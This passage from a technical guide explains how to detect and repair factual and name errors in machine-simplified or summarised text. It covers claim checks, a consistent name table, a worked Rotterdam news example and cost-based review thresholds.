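1. A model lists up to ten claims from the summary, with particular attention to names, dates and numbers.
2. Two other models compare each claim with the start of the article, Wikipedia and web search results. Each gives a score from 0 (supported) to 1 (contradicted).
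3. If the average score for any claim is above 0.5, the first model rewrites only the words at fault.
4. The system repeats the check, for at most three rounds.

The worst claim triggers the repair, which is safer than averaging over all claims. Outside sources are less suitable for a strict check because they can support an addition that the article doesn't support.

Xie and Ni ran the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error such as a changed name or date. It left all 43 correct summaries untouched but hardly repaired the faulty ones, whose average factuality score, as judged by a language model, rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100. When a different model did the rewriting, the system made no changes.

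The human ratings seem to have improved more than these results can explain. Three evaluators rated 50 summaries before and after correction, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. Yet the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries. If it changed one in ten, those summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each, when the largest possible gain is four.

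The 43 untouched summaries are some evidence that cautious repair adds few new errors, although a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 6% or 7%. A developer should measure this rate by running the repair on outputs that people have confirmed as correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the repair fixes 80% of those but breaks 5% of the sound ones. Running it on all 1,000 would fix 40 outputs and break about 48. If a check first selected 100 suspicious outputs, including 45 of the faulty ones, the repair would fix 36 and break about three.

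### Long texts rewritten in pieces

A model that rewrites a long text one passage at a time may not have access to the names it used earlier. *Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which language models rewrote *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e". Miss Baker could become "Miss Bakar" in one passage and "Miss Baking" in another.

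They addressed this with a fixed table of replacement names. NER found the names containing an "e", and a program replaced each with its own alternative, which stayed the same throughout the book. They tested several parts of their system by removing them, but didn't test the table separately, so its effect is unknown.

Such a table should cover every name, not only those with an "e". The opening page of Balasubramanian and colleagues' version contains the misspelling "Gatbsy" and changes Midas to "Midus". The table would not have protected either name, since neither original has an "e". They also report that a character's pronouns could change gender within the same context.

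Simplification gives less reason to alter names, but a simplifier can still vary them from passage to passage. For each name, the table should give the full form for the first mention, one short form for later mentions, the right pronoun, and any approved explanation. The developer can include the relevant rows in the prompt for each passage.

After joining the passages, a program should compare every name in the finished text with the table. A near match such as "Whitcomb" is probably a distortion. The program should also confirm that the full form of each name comes first. This requires checking the whole document, because if the model drops "Clara Whitcombe" from the opening passage, a later "Whitcombe" will still match the source, but the reader won't know who she is.

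### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to simplify this invented news item for port workers who read with difficulty and deal with both companies:

> Clara Whitcombe has replaced Pieter Hoeksma as chief engineer at Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam. Hoeksma, who taught her at Delft University, is returning to his former employer, Halden Lines.

The developer runs NER, checks the resulting list against the text, and marks five names as needed (Clara Whitcombe, Pieter Hoeksma, Norvane Shipping, Rotterdam and Halden Lines) and Delft University as optional. The prompt describes the readers, lists the needed and optional names, forbids other names, and allows a surname or a clear pronoun after the first mention. The model returns four candidates.

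| Candidate | Unsupported names | Needed names missing |
|---|---|---|
| A. Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam has a new chief engineer. | None | Whitcombe, Hoeksma, Halden Lines |
| B. Clara Whitcombe is the new chief engineer at Norvane Shipping in Antwerp. She took over from Pieter Hoeksma. He is going back to Halden Lines. | Antwerp | Rotterdam |
| C. Pieter Hoeksma is the new chief engineer at Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam. He took over from Clara Whitcombe. She is going back to Halden Lines. | None | None |
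| D. Clara Whitcombe is the new chief engineer at Norvane Shipping. She took over from Pieter Hoeksma. He is going back to Halden Lines. | None | Rotterdam |

A rule that checks only for unsupported names would accept A, which leaves out both people. A rule that also counts missing names would rank C first, with perfect entity precision and perfect recall of the needed names, even though C swaps the two engineers.

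The check on statements should find this. The question "Who is the new chief engineer at Norvane Shipping?" has the answer Whitcombe in the source and Hoeksma in C. The developer should reject C because repairing it is risky. Exchanging the two names would correct the first sentence but leave the wrong pronouns in the next two: "He took over from Pieter Hoeksma. She is going back to Halden Lines."

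Candidate D shows the opposite mistake. Suppose its last sentence forms a separate paragraph, and the program compares the source and D one paragraph at a time. It finds "Hoeksma" in the second paragraph of the source but only "He" in the second paragraph of D, so it reports a missing name. This is a false alarm, since Hoeksma is the only man in the text and the previous sentence names him. Comparing the whole documents avoids this error.

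D's real fault is the missing city. A small repair adds "in Rotterdam" after "Norvane Shipping", and the developer runs all the checks again. This second round matters because a careless repair could have put Halden Lines in Rotterdam, which the count of names would accept. The corrected version passes:

> Clara Whitcombe is the new chief engineer at Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam. She took over from Pieter Hoeksma. He is going back to Halden Lines.

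Replacing Antwerp with Rotterdam in B would have produced the same words. If neither repair had passed, the developer would have sent a person the item, the source sentence and the reason for each warning. A person should also read a random sample of the texts that pass.

### Setting thresholds

Most checks on statements produce a score, so the developer has to decide which scores should send a text to a person for review. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error would do compared with the effort of a review.

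Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain an invented name. At a high threshold, the check flags 40 outputs and catches 12 of the 20. At a low threshold, it flags 200 and catches 19. Suppose also that each review adds one point to a total penalty, and each missed error adds 100 points in a medical leaflet but ten in a children's news story.

| Threshold | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost, leaflet | Total cost, children's story |
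|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 8 | 840 | 120 |
| Low | 200 | 1 | 300 | 210 |

The low threshold costs less for the leaflet, and the high one costs less for the children's story. If the check gives reliable probabilities, the threshold can be calculated directly from the costs. A review is worthwhile when the probability of an error is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. This ratio is 1% for the leaflet and 10% for the story.

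Developers need to judge omitted names separately from wrong ones. A children's story about an election may be better without the deputy finance minister, so the developer can leave that name off the list of needed names and skip the check for it. But naming the wrong winner is a serious error, and wrongly naming someone as a criminal could harm a real person, even in a text for children.

In a leaflet, whether it is worse to omit a name or to add one can change from one sentence to the next. If a list of medicines to avoid omits diclofenac, a patient may take something dangerous, whereas wrongly adding a medicine may only make the patient avoid a safe one. In a list of safe medicines, wrongly adding one is the more dangerous error. The developer should therefore weight errors by the role of the list as well as by the type of error.

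Default thresholds don't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. Xie and Ni chose 0.5 because it is the middle of their scale, and they suggest lowering it to catch more errors. The detector in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* uses thresholds that maximise F1 for sentences, documents, or both together. F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally, which suits a competition but not checking a leaflet.

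The right threshold for that detector also depends on the length of the text. The detector marks a document as faulty if it flags any sentence in it, so at a threshold that works well for single sentences, it can flag most long documents. A developer should choose the threshold using labelled texts of the same length as those the system will process, and choose it again after changing the model. If a new model makes far fewer errors, most warnings at the old threshold may be false alarms.
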